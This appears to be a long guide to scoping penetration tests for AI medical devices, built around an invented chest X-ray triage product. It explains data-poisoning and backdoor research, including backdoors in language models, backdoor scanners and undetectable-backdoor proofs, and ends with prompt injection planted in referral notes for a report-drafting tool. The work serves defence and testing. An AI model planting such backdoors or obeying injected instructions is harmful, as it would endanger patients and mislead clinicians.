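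The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the researchers taught a finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

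These results undermine the belief that a large dataset dilutes poison. Other attacks may need more or fewer than 250 poisoned documents, and none of the models classified images. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. When they continued training some models on clean text, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened.

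Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study of medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine*. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary from AHRQ PSNet, describes the study as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 generated articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent.

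TechSpot reports that at this level of poisoning, more than 7 per cent of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Without a clean model's error rate for comparison, that figure does not show how many of the errors the poisoning caused. The more important finding for a manufacturer is that the most popular open-source benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the work. The team also built a fact-checker that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content.

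The researchers estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. They scaled the number of poisoned articles with the size of the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor did not need more poisoned documents as the dataset grew. The difference may come from the attacker's goal. A larger dataset contains more correct text about vaccines to counteract false claims about them, but it still contains almost no other uses of a rare trigger phrase.

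For medical images, the usual reference is a paper by Abtahi and colleagues, which is an analysis rather than an experiment. They reviewed 41 security studies and constructed eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare AI. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for an attack, whatever the size of the dataset, with success rates typically 60 per cent or more. For the type of network common in radiology, they give a success rate of 70 to 95 per cent.

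That range comes from laboratory benchmarks, mostly of everyday images but including some medical datasets. According to the paper, the number stays constant because 250 samples, repeated over three to five passes through the data, expose the model to the trigger 750 to 1,250 times, however much clean data there is. This is plausible, but it doesn't account for the clean examples, which can weaken a backdoor.

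In one of the eight scenarios, which closely resembles the attack on the triage product, an insider with access to the PACS adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and a pneumonia model begins to miss the disease in one demographic group. Abtahi and colleagues describe all eight scenarios as projections. They have medium confidence in five, including this one, and low confidence in the other three. Their estimate that hospitals would take 6 to 12 months to notice the pneumonia attack is expert judgement.

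Performance validation is more likely to catch this attack than the one triggered by the mark in the corner. The trigger here is the patient's demographic group, which occurs naturally in the validation films, so breaking down results by group could reveal the misses. Abtahi and colleagues worry that staff would mistake these misses for a familiar health disparity. A manufacturer should therefore investigate any new gap between groups, even if it resembles a known disparity.

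### What an audit of the films would find

The manufacturer could have people check some of the training films. Suppose the analyst's 50 poisoned films are among 20,000, or 0.25 per cent, and an auditor picks 500 at random. Each film has a 2.5 per cent chance of being picked, so the chance that none of the 50 is picked is about 0.975^50, or 28 per cent, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 72 per cent.

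| Training films | Poisoned films | Share poisoned | Chance that 500 random films include at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 | 0.25% | 72% |
| 20,000 | 250 | 1.25% | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | 12% |

The audit helps only if the auditor recognises a poisoned film. If an auditor would notice one poisoned film in five, the chance of catching any in the first case falls from 72 to about 22 per cent. The analyst's films are fairly easy to spot in one respect, because a radiologist who compares image and label will see a collapsed lung marked "routine". But labels taken from reports also contain innocent mistakes. If 2 per cent of the labels are wrong for ordinary reasons, the 500 films will include about ten such errors and, on average, 1.25 poisoned films. The auditor may correct all of them without suspecting an attack. In a clean-label attack, the image and the label agree,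 so comparing them finds nothing.

Sampling hospital by hospital works better than sampling the whole collection. Abtahi and colleagues describe 250 poisoned samples from one of 50 institutions as "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection", since they are 0.025 per cent of the total. But they are 1.25 per cent of that institution's 20,000 samples, so 500 drawn from that institution would almost certainly include one. The drawback is that taking 500 films from each of 50 hospitals means reading 25,000.

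### Trying to get write access

A conventional penetration tester can attack the places where the manufacturer keeps its training films, labels, training code and model files. For the triage product, the tester might start with a customer hospital's upload account and check whether it can overwrite the films it sent last year, overwrite another hospital's films, or reach the table of labels. The tester might also check whether an ordinary employee's account can replace the model file that the next release will use.

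The tester does not need poisoned films for this work, because writing a harmless file to a location that should have blocked it is enough proof. As in any penetration test, a failed attempt proves much less than a successful one.

Neither outcome shows whether someone used the route last year. To find that out, the manufacturer needs access logs that cover that period, and an intruder may have altered those too.

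The test also misses the analyst, who had permission to write. Abtahi and colleagues describe a more extreme scenario, which they rate as low confidence and for which they know of no precedent. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to attend appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. Software transcribes the visits into the patients' records, and the health system later trains its models on those records. Nobody gains unauthorised access, so a tester looking for it would find nothing.

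### Sending marked records through a copy of the pipeline

Testers can check the controls on authorised contributors by acting as a contributor. They submit harmless records, each with a hidden identifier, to a staging copy of the pipeline (a separate installation configured like the real one) and follow each record until a control stops it or it reaches the list of films for training.

The test records should have different kinds of defects. Some could have a file that no longer matches its hash, some could come from a hospital that is not a customer, and some could be near-duplicates. The most informative are valid films sent from a valid account with reports that contradict the image, and films with an unusual mark in the corner. Suppose the testers send ten of each of these five kinds. The pipeline might reject all 20 records with a bad hash or an unknown sender, flag six of the near-duplicates,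 and accept every film with a false report or a mark. The manufacturer would then know that its controls check where a file came from and whether it is intact, but not whether its label is true.

A record that gets through shows a gap that the analyst could have used. If the controls stop every record, the manufacturer has evidence about those kinds of record only, since a cleverer attacker would send something else. The test also does not show whether films already in the store have been poisoned. The staging copy has to be completely separate from the real collection, because a marked record that leaks into the collection would poison it, even if the record's author meant it to be harmless.

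Developers can take the experiment further by training a model on the staging data. They might add 50 marked films with false labels, then 100, then 250, and measure after each run how often the mark turns an urgent film into a routine one. This requires several training runs and is closer to research than to penetration testing. But it would replace a figure based on everyday photographs with one for the manufacturer's own model, and that figure determines how many films an audit needs to cover.

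### Scanning the finished model for triggers

Testers who receive only the finished model can look for the trigger itself, but they can't realistically find it by guessing. A patch of four by four pixels with 256 levels of brightness has about 3 × 10^38 possible patterns at each position in the image.

Many backdoor scanners use gradients, as evasion attacks do, but a typical scanner looks for one small change that switches the model's output from "urgent" to "routine" on many different films. If a tiny patch has that effect, the developers may have trained the model on films that contained it.

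A hit does not prove poisoning, because a model can have such a weakness without anyone having planted it. The manufacturer should search the training set for films with a similar patch, and should treat the hit as an evasion finding in the meantime, since an attacker could use the patch whatever its origin. A clean scan proves even less, because a scanner that looks for small patches may miss a trigger that slightly changes the contrast of the whole film. Testers can measure part of this problem by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model and checking whether the scanner finds it. Without that control, "no trigger found" could mean that the scanner does not work on this kind of model.

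Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no scanner can find every backdoor planted by an attacker who trains the model for a client. In one of their constructions, the attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input carries a valid signature in its least noticeable details, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it and the clean model give different answers. The construction works on any model, but the guarantee of undetectability does not cover a tester who can inspect the model's workings.

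Another construction cannot be detected even by a tester who has the complete model and all the training data. The attacker runs the proper training algorithm on the proper data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple kinds of model, those based on random features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice. A modern X-ray classifier has many layers, so this stronger result does not directly cover it.

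The hospital analyst is a much weaker attacker, who can contribute films but cannot choose the random numbers or rewrite the model. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable" because of existing statistical defences. So although their theorem is a reason to distrust a model from an unknown trainer, it does little to justify giving up on finding the analyst's 50 films.

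*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a further reason for optimism about poisoned labels. A training run that plants a backdoor from labelled examples has, in effect, learned the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the rule by running the same procedure. Poisoning therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for that defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

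A penetration tester can't use the proof to scan an unknown model, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and claims only the former. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who craft the poisoned inputs to suit the secret rule instead of relying on the labels. The proof would be most useful after an incident, when investigators who had found the analyst's films could work out what the mark does and block every film that has it.

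### What has to come from records and suppliers

Much of the evidence about poisoning concerns events before the test or at another company. Testers cannot produce that evidence, but they can test the controls it depends on.

| Question | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the film and its label stay as the hospital sent them? | A hash that the hospital computes before sending, and a log of every later change to the label | Whether someone altered the film or report before the hospital computed the hash |
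| Which records came from a suspect hospital or annotator? | A provenance record for each film and label | Whether those records are false |
| Is the model in the cloud the one that passed validation? | A digital signature on the model file, which the service checks before loading it | Whether the model was clean when the manufacturer signed it |
| How did a supplier make its pre-trained component? | An audit of the supplier's data sources, access controls and training records | Anything the supplier hides or does not know |
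| Did the annotators label honestly? | Independent second labels for a random sample | Errors that both annotators make, and clean-label attacks |

For example, a tester can swap the signed model file for an unsigned one in the staging copy and see whether the service loads it. A tester can also pick 20 training films and ask for the history of each. If the manufacturer cannot say where four of them came from, it also could not remove a bad contributor's films after an incident. The manufacturer has to keep these records long term, because Karolinska Institutet (2026), where Abtahi works, warns that problems may become visible only months or even years after the poisoning.

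Third-party components need the most evidence from outside the test, since the supplier may be the attacker or the attacker's victim. Further training on the manufacturer's own films does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors persist through gradient descent, the standard training method. If the manufacturer specifies the training and only rents the computing, it could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm. Such proofs take much more work than the training alone, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem considerably harder when the supplier also contributes the expertise. A manufacturer that cannot audit a component's supplier may do better to choose another component, even if it is less accurate or more expensive, than to pay for a longer scan.

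### Why retraining changes the answer

When a manufacturer trains a model once and never updates it, any data poisoning that affects the model happened before the penetration test. Breaking into the data store in March 2026 would show that the store is insecure now, but not whether someone changed the films in 2024. Securing the store would not repair the model either. The useful evidence is in the history of the training data, and a penetration test contributes mainly by scanning the finished model file and checking that nobody can replace it.

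When a manufacturer regularly retrains the model on data from the store, anyone who can tamper with that data can affect the next version of the device. Write-access tests and marked records then directly help protect the device, because the manufacturer can close a gap they reveal before the next collection of films arrives. The argument for including the pipeline in the scope is much stronger here than for a model that never changes.

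Poisoned films can also affect the model each time it is retrained. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor weakened because the later training text was clean. But the triage manufacturer adds new films to the old collection and trains on everything, so the analyst's 50 films would be used again every year until someone removed them. An analyst who failed with 50 films could add another 50 the following year. A limit on suspicious films in each yearly delivery would not catch this unless the manufacturer also kept a running total for each hospital.

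Each kind of evidence goes out of date at a different time. A scan applies only to the version scanned, so testers have to repeat it on every retrained model. The marked-record test remains informative until someone changes the pipeline or its controls. A supplier audit may remain valid for years if the component stays the same. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can include these repeat checks in it.

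Abtahi and colleagues propose running the current version of a model beside earlier ones and having radiologists review the films on which they disagree. They have not validated the method or assessed its cost. It could reveal a new pattern of misses in one group of patients, but it could not reveal an error triggered by a mark in the corner of a film until a film with that mark arrived. If the poisoned data entered the training set before the earliest version in the comparison was trained, every version might make the same mistake.

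The FDA's draft suggests a further check after release through a performance monitoring plan, which may cover shifts in the input data and signs of corruption in the data pipeline, such as missing values and duplicate records. The agency generally does not require such a plan for 510(k) devices, but a manufacturer that retrains on its customers' films has a good reason to write one anyway, because the films it monitors will later become training data.

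## A worked scope for the chest X-ray triage product

To write its scope, the manufacturer of the triage product can list the assets and data flows, state the harms, name the attackers, and then assign each threat to the penetration test, another test or a document. The product and all its test results and effort figures below are invented.

### Assets and data flows

Espinosa, in *Scoping a Medical Device Penetration Test*, recommends starting from the architecture diagrams that the manufacturer prepares for the FDA, and including every interface that crosses a trust boundary. Espinosa founded Blue Goat Cyber, which sells such tests, so the advice favours wide scopes, but the diagrams are still the obvious place to begin. For the triage product, they show six flows:

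1. films from the PACS to the gateway
2. films from the gateway to the cloud service, with a code in place of the patient's name
3. priorities from the cloud service to the gateway, and from there to the worklist
4. software updates from the manufacturer to the gateway
5. new model versions from the manufacturer to the cloud service
6. films and reports from customer hospitals to the training store

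The assets are the films and reports, the model file, the keys that sign updates, the table on the gateway that links codes to names, and the cut-off of 0.5 that turns a score into a priority. The cut-off is easy to overlook, but an attacker who raised it to 0.99 would make nearly every film "routine" without changing the model.

### Harms

The first harm is a missed urgent case, in which a film's label changes from "urgent" to "routine" although the collapsed lung is still visible. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats attacks that push a model's answer in one chosen direction as among the most critical in medical imaging. Its examples include a diseased chest film that the model classifies as normal.

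The second harm is a worklist full of false alerts, which Pal and colleagues point out a realistic attack could also produce. If a radiologist reads ten films an hour, 40 falsely urgent films ahead of a truly urgent one delay it by four hours. The testers should therefore try to make the model rate routine films as urgent as well as urgent films as routine.

The third harm is a leak of patient data. Replacing the patient's name in the DICOM header may not prevent it, because the header can also hold the date of birth, the record number, the referring doctor's name and clinical notes. Some films also have the patient's name in the picture itself.

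An outage could cause delays too. Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a radiotherapy equipment maker, that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. The triage product has a simpler fallback, because radiologists can read films in order of arrival, but they need to know that the sorting has stopped.

### Attackers

The scope names six attackers and the access each one starts with:

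- an intruder on the hospital network, who has a network port but no account
- a clerk at a referring clinic, who can send films and may see the resulting priority
- someone with one hospital's gateway credentials, whether an administrator or a thief
- a data analyst who prepares a hospital's yearly export
- an employee of the manufacturer, or someone using that employee's account
- a supplier of a software library or a pre-trained model

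The intruder needs little skill to impersonate the PACS if the gateway recognises it only by its AE title, the name each machine announces in DICOM. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the AE title as a way to route messages, not to prove identity. The AE title travels unencrypted, and any other machine can copy it.

Yaben and colleagues scanned the internet for DICOM services in January 2026. After removing decoys and other false hits, they counted 3,979 services, all of which lacked encryption and accepted connections without authentication. For ethical reasons, they only connected to each service and checked that it responded, so the study does not show how many would have accepted a false film. It also does not cover services reachable only from inside a hospital, as the triage gateway should be. It does show that a manufacturer cannot assume hospitals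 protect DICOM connections properly.

### The scope

| Threat | In or out | Tester's access | Method | Success criterion | Who judges clinical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICOM listener on the gateway | In | A port on the imaging network, no account | Malformed files; films from a machine that borrows the PACS's name | The gateway crashes, runs the tester's code or accepts the film | A radiologist, if a priority changes |
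| Cloud interface | In, except the cloud provider's platform | One test hospital's gateway credentials | Requests for a second test hospital's data | The tester reads or changes anything of the second hospital's | A radiologist, if a priority changes; a privacy officer rates leaks |
| Model file | In | An ordinary developer's account on a staging copy | Unsigned model, outdated model, altered cut-off | The service runs it | Nobody: assume that any output is possible |
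| Image altered in transit | In, except subtle pixel changes | Control of the link from the PACS to the gateway | A healthy stranger's film; a painted-out collapsed lung | "Urgent" becomes "routine" without an alert | A radiologist, from the original film |
| Crafted image from a submitting site | In, for six days | A referring clinic's account, which shows only the priority | Header changes, crude edits, then films built on a substitute model | The priority changes although the diagnosis has not | Two radiologists, who do not know which films are altered |
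| Returned training data | Access and intake checks in; films already stored out | A hospital's upload account | Overwriting old films; sending marked test records | A forbidden write works, or a bad record reaches the training list | A radiologist, for labels that contradict the film |
| Model extraction | Out, except limits on requests | The clinic's account and the gateway credentials | A burst of films | No limit or alert stops the tester by an agreed number | Nobody |
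| Worklist output | In | A port on the hospital network, no account | Forged, replayed or altered priority messages | The worklist shows a priority that the service did not issue | A radiologist, from the resulting delay |

The testers should send the listener a harmless file that is both an image and a program, to see whether the gateway removes the program or passes it on to the cloud. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a 2019 demonstration in which Ortiz combined an executable program with a DICOM file that still opened normally as an image.

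The worklist row has a precedent in HL7, a family of standards for messages between hospital systems. The same paper describes a 2018 tool that Dameff and colleagues used to read and alter HL7 messages in transit. If the gateway reports priorities over unprotected HL7, a tester can change "urgent" in a message without attacking the model.

Blue Goat Cyber's *Medical Device Penetration Testing for Imaging AI & SaMD* (SaMD is software as a medical device) gives ideas for the cloud row, including testing for a shared cache. To save computing, a service might store each result under a hash of the film's pixels, and then return one hospital's result to another that sends the same film. The testers can check for this by sending the same film from both test hospitals. They should also put invented names in unusual header fields and in the image itself, and see which names reach the cloud.

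The firm also looks for combinations of header values that make a product return a confident "normal" without running the model. The source is a sales page and gives no evidence of how often this happens, but the check takes little enough effort to come first in the crafted-image row. A clerk might only need to label a chest film as a hand film to stop the PACS from forwarding it, and the patient would then get no priority.

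After that, the testers try cropped and darkened films, and then films crafted using a substitute model. The firm tests "clinically plausible perturbations the device must reject or flag" and dismisses academic adversarial examples. If a darkened film still shows the collapsed lung, this product should mark it "urgent" or tell someone that it could not score it, instead of just rejecting it.

The manufacturer should also decide in advance what rate of attack success it will accept. A clinical model need not survive the strongest known attack, but nobody should deploy one without any evaluation. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) attributes this sensible position to Wiens and colleagues, who published a roadmap for machine learning in healthcare in 2019.

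### Why extraction is mostly out

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They sent it 5,000 frames from public videos, recorded only its top prediction for each, and trained their own model on those predictions and on further frames they had not sent. The best copy was 77.05 per cent accurate, compared with 90.16 per cent for the original and about 70 per cent for each of two radiologists. None of the three defences they tried consistently reduced the copies' accuracy.

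A customer hospital that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day would collect 5,000 priorities in five days of ordinary work, and no limit on requests could stop it from training a copy of the model. A clinic that sends 20 films a day would need 250 days to collect as many. The testers therefore check only whether the service notices a sudden burst from either account.

Copying the model does not directly harm a patient, and the crafted-image row already provides the testers with a substitute model to practise on. A substitute trained on the product's own outputs might work better than one trained on public films, so the manufacturer should supply that kind of substitute if it can make one easily.

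### The other exclusions

| Excluded | Reason | Other evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's platform | The provider's rules of engagement do not allow the test | The provider's audit reports | A change of provider or of its rules |
| The hospital's PACS, X-ray machines and network | The hospital owns them, and the test assumes an intruder is already inside | Security instructions for hospitals | The manufacturer begins to supply any of them |
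| Subtle pixel changes in transit | An attacker on this link can replace the whole film | The crafted-image row | The gateway begins to reject films that look different from the archived original |
| Poisoned films already in the training store | A test of the finished product cannot reliably find them | A label audit, hash records and supplier audits | A contributing hospital or supplier reports a breach |
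| Making a full copy of the model | Copying alone harms no patient | Records of the request limits | The product begins to show scores to senders |
| Overloading the cloud service | The attack could disrupt other customers | A load test, and a drill with the service switched off | A new hosting arrangement |

The scope excludes the hospital's equipment, so the hospital may have to restrict which machines can reach the gateway. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe any risk they transfer to users and consider including it as a task in usability testing. Someone from a hospital's IT department should therefore try to set up the restriction using only the manual. If that person fails, the manufacturer cannot rely on the restriction.

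### How the three views would fill the disputed rows

All three views would keep the rows for the listener, the cloud interface, the model file and the worklist more or less unchanged.

A manufacturer that prefers the narrow scope would mark the crafted image "out" and refer to a separate robustness study. It would keep the row for images altered in transit, but the testers would succeed if they changed any part of an image undetected, with no need for a radiologist to review it. For training data, the testers would check the upload account's permissions and leave false labels to the data quality team.

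Under the wide scope, the testers would receive the model file and run gradient attacks as well as the clerk's attack. They would try subtle pixel changes on the link to the gateway, extract a copy of the model with several thousand queries, and perhaps train test models on poisoned films. Testing with crafted images could easily take 20 days instead of six.

The table follows the third view, so its entries depend on facts about the customers. The crafted image is in scope because referring clinics can send films. If no customer accepted outside films, the manufacturer could mark the row "out" and cite a failed attempt to import such a film as evidence. If insurers began to use the priority to decide payments, clinics would have a reason to make subtle changes to films, and testing for this would warrant more days.

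### Terms of the test

The contract should specify which versions of the model file, the cut-off, the code that scales the films and the gateway software will be tested. Espinosa recommends testing after the design freeze and before verification and validation close, so that the findings apply to the product on sale and the developers still have time to fix them. For the triage product, this means testing after the yearly retraining and before the release.

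The testers work on a separate installation with its own PACS, gateway and worklist. Its cloud service needs two invented hospitals so that the testers can check whether it keeps customers apart. The testers also need accounts for every role.

Espinosa warns against making testers spend days breaking through an access control to reach the part they are meant to examine. He would give them access and test the control separately. The manufacturer can therefore give testers direct access to the link between the PACS and the gateway, and record that the test assumed this access.

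The films must not identify patients. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (2025) proposes synthetic data for testing medical language models, partly because such data need no approval from an ethics board. Synthetic films are fine for testing the listener or the upload account. For crafted images, the testers should use de-identified films of real patients, since the model may respond differently to synthetic ones. They should also avoid films from the training set, on which the model may perform unusually well.

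The query budget is 20 submissions for each of 100 films, or 2,000 in all. This small a sample leaves a wide margin of error, which the report should state. Two radiologists each judge 200 films, half of them altered. At a minute per film, this takes each of them a little over three hours. One of them is also on call throughout the test, so the testers don't spend a day on an alteration that hides the collapsed lung.

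The team needs at least one person who can exploit network software and one who can attack image models. *AVISE* (2026), a paper on a framework for evaluating the security of AI systems, names the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Counterfit as existing tools for the second job. The test report should give the version and settings of each tool, along with the five elements the FDA asks for.

An illustrative budget is 30 tester-days: four for the listener, five for the cloud interface, two for the model file, three for images in transit, six for crafted images, three for training data, one for request limits, two for the worklist and four for the report. Blue Goat Cyber advertises a starting price of about $15,000 for a simple device. Testing a product with a gateway, a cloud service and a model would presumably cost more.

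Before signing, the manufacturer could ask the FDA about the disputed rows through a Q-submission, a formal request for feedback that the agency recommends for discussing cybersecurity design. Espinosa notes that a question about scope otherwise comes months after the test, when it is harder to repeat.

### A sample finding

> **Finding 4. An intruder on the imaging network can lower a patient's priority by sending another person's film.** The testers examined gateway 3.2.1 and model 2026-A at a cut-off of 0.5. They had one port on the test hospital's imaging network and no account, and they read the PACS's AE title from unencrypted traffic. They chose 40 de-identified films that the product had marked "urgent", on each of which two radiologists had confirmed a collapsed lung. For each film, they sent the gateway a healthy person's film with the original patient's identifiers, from a machine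 using the PACS's AE title. The gateway accepted all 40 films, and no component raised an alert. The worklist changed 38 patients from "urgent" to "routine", while the model scored the other two healthy films as urgent. As a control, the testers resent the original films from the same machine, and all 40 stayed "urgent". The radiologists judged that all 38 patients needed prompt review. At the hospital that supplied worklist records, "routine" adds a median wait of 50 minutes. The archive still holds the correct film, so the radiologist who opens it has no sign of the substitution. The testers did not examine whether an outsider can reach the imaging network at a customer hospital, and they did not measure the model's resistance to altered films in this test. The gateway should require a certificate from every machine that sends films, and it should hold any second film that would lower an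 existing priority until a member of staff confirms it. A retest should repeat the attack without a certificate, with an expired one and with one from another hospital.

The manufacturer knows how its customers use the worklist, so it rates the severity of the harm in its own assessment, and the finding leaves that rating out.

### A sample exclusion statement

> This test excludes poisoned films already in the training store, so it does not show whether model 2026-A learned from any. The testers had no access to the 412,000 stored films, and no test of the finished model can reliably find an unknown trigger. In audit A-17, a second radiologist checked the labels of 500 films from each of the eight largest contributors and found no unusual pattern of errors. Hash records cover every film received since January 2025, but 61 per cent of the films arrived before then, and the manufacturer cannot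 show that nobody changed them. The manufacturer's head of data quality is responsible for this exclusion. It should be reconsidered if a contributor reports a breach, an audit finds unexplained errors, or the manufacturer adds films from a new source.

A reviewer may well ask about the 61 per cent, but that is better than a report that omits the training store and leaves the reviewer to guess whether anyone considered it.

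### When to test again

The testers should repeat the tests in the crafted-image row whenever the model gets new weights, even if the developers have changed nothing else. They can first resend the altered films from the previous test, which takes about an hour, and then build new ones. They should also confirm that the service refuses the old model file, whose signature may still be valid. The listener and the worklist can wait for the yearly test. Blue Goat Cyber advises that a predetermined change control plan must state which security tests a retrained model must pass before release.

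The manufacturer has to revisit the list of attackers when the product gets a new input source. For example, if hospitals begin to accept X-rays that patients upload through a website, the listener row needs a second entry for the website, the crafted-image row needs an attacker who controls the file from the start, and the request limits must allow for thousands of new senders.

Changing the threshold can change the test results. If an attack lowers a film's score from 0.92 to 0.65, the film stays "urgent" at a threshold of 0.5 but becomes "routine" at 0.7. Lowering the threshold makes it harder to hide a case and easier to flood the worklist. If the manufacturer kept the scores from the last test, it can recount the successful attacks at the new threshold without sending any more films. The recount gives only a minimum, because the testers aimed at the old threshold and might do better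 against the new one.

Hospitals may install gateway updates at different times, and the FDA recommends assessing vulnerabilities for every version still in use. The testers should therefore try each new model with both the oldest gateway version the manufacturer supports and the latest.

### Two variants and the rows they change

The first variant is a controller that sets insulin doses using readings from a wireless glucose sensor. The second drafts radiology reports with a supplier's language model, which the manufacturer can use but not inspect.

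| Row in the triage scope | Insulin controller | Report-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| DICOM listener | Becomes the wireless receiver | Stays, with referral notes and earlier reports as further inputs |
| Cloud interface | Adds the phone app | Adds the connection to the supplier |
| Model file | Stays, and may also be on the patient's phone | Out; the contract and supplier audits replace the test |
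| Image altered in transit | Becomes a false glucose reading, for every supported sensor | Adds altered text |
| Crafted image from a submitting site | Becomes a false meal entry | Becomes prompt injection |
| Returned training data | In, if the controller keeps learning from the patient | Out; the contract states whether the supplier trains on the reports |
| Model extraction | Unchanged | Becomes leaked instructions or patient text |
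| Worklist output | Becomes the command to the pump | Becomes the draft report |

The insulin variant is slightly ahead of the market. Mitra and colleagues note that the automated insulin delivery devices then on sale did not use machine learning, but expect some of the control algorithms to use it soon. They list seven systems with FDA approval, many of which work with more than one sensor.

Different companies make the sensor, the phone and the pump, and the patient often connects them. Hallajiyan and colleagues argue that the controller's manufacturer may still be liable if it fails to anticipate false readings from another company's sensor. The scope therefore needs a separate test for each supported sensor.

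The testers should first record a genuine high reading and replay it later, which may work even if they cannot decrypt it. They should also check whether an unpaired transmitter can send readings and whether electromagnetic interference can distort them.

The success criterion has to cover several hours, because doses add up. In a simplified example where one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 3 millimoles per litre, one surplus unit takes the patient from 7 to 4, and a second to about 1, which can be fatal. The testers use a pump on a bench and a computer simulation of a patient, and a diabetes specialist sets the dangerous glucose level in advance. The command to the pump deserves the most testing time, since no radiologist or other clinician checks it before the pump carries it out.

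Prompt injection is the central test for the report-drafting tool. The tester uses a clinic's account to plant an instruction in a referral note, an earlier report or the margin of a film, and a radiologist compares the resulting draft with the film. The attack succeeds if the draft omits or invents a finding. A separate usability study should measure how often radiologists sign such a draft without correcting it.

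*AVISE* cites earlier work according to which most frameworks for testing the security of language models treat each run as an isolated event, although a model's answers vary between runs. If an injection works on one attempt in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and 20 attempts will all miss it about 12 per cent of the time. The report should give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

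The manufacturer may not be able to freeze the model version, because the supplier can change the model without notice. The contract should require a fixed version or a warning before each change, and the manufacturer should repeat the injection tests after every change. It can also run a small set of known injections every night and compare the results. It needs the supplier's permission for all of these tests, since attacks on the tool are also attacks on the supplier's service.
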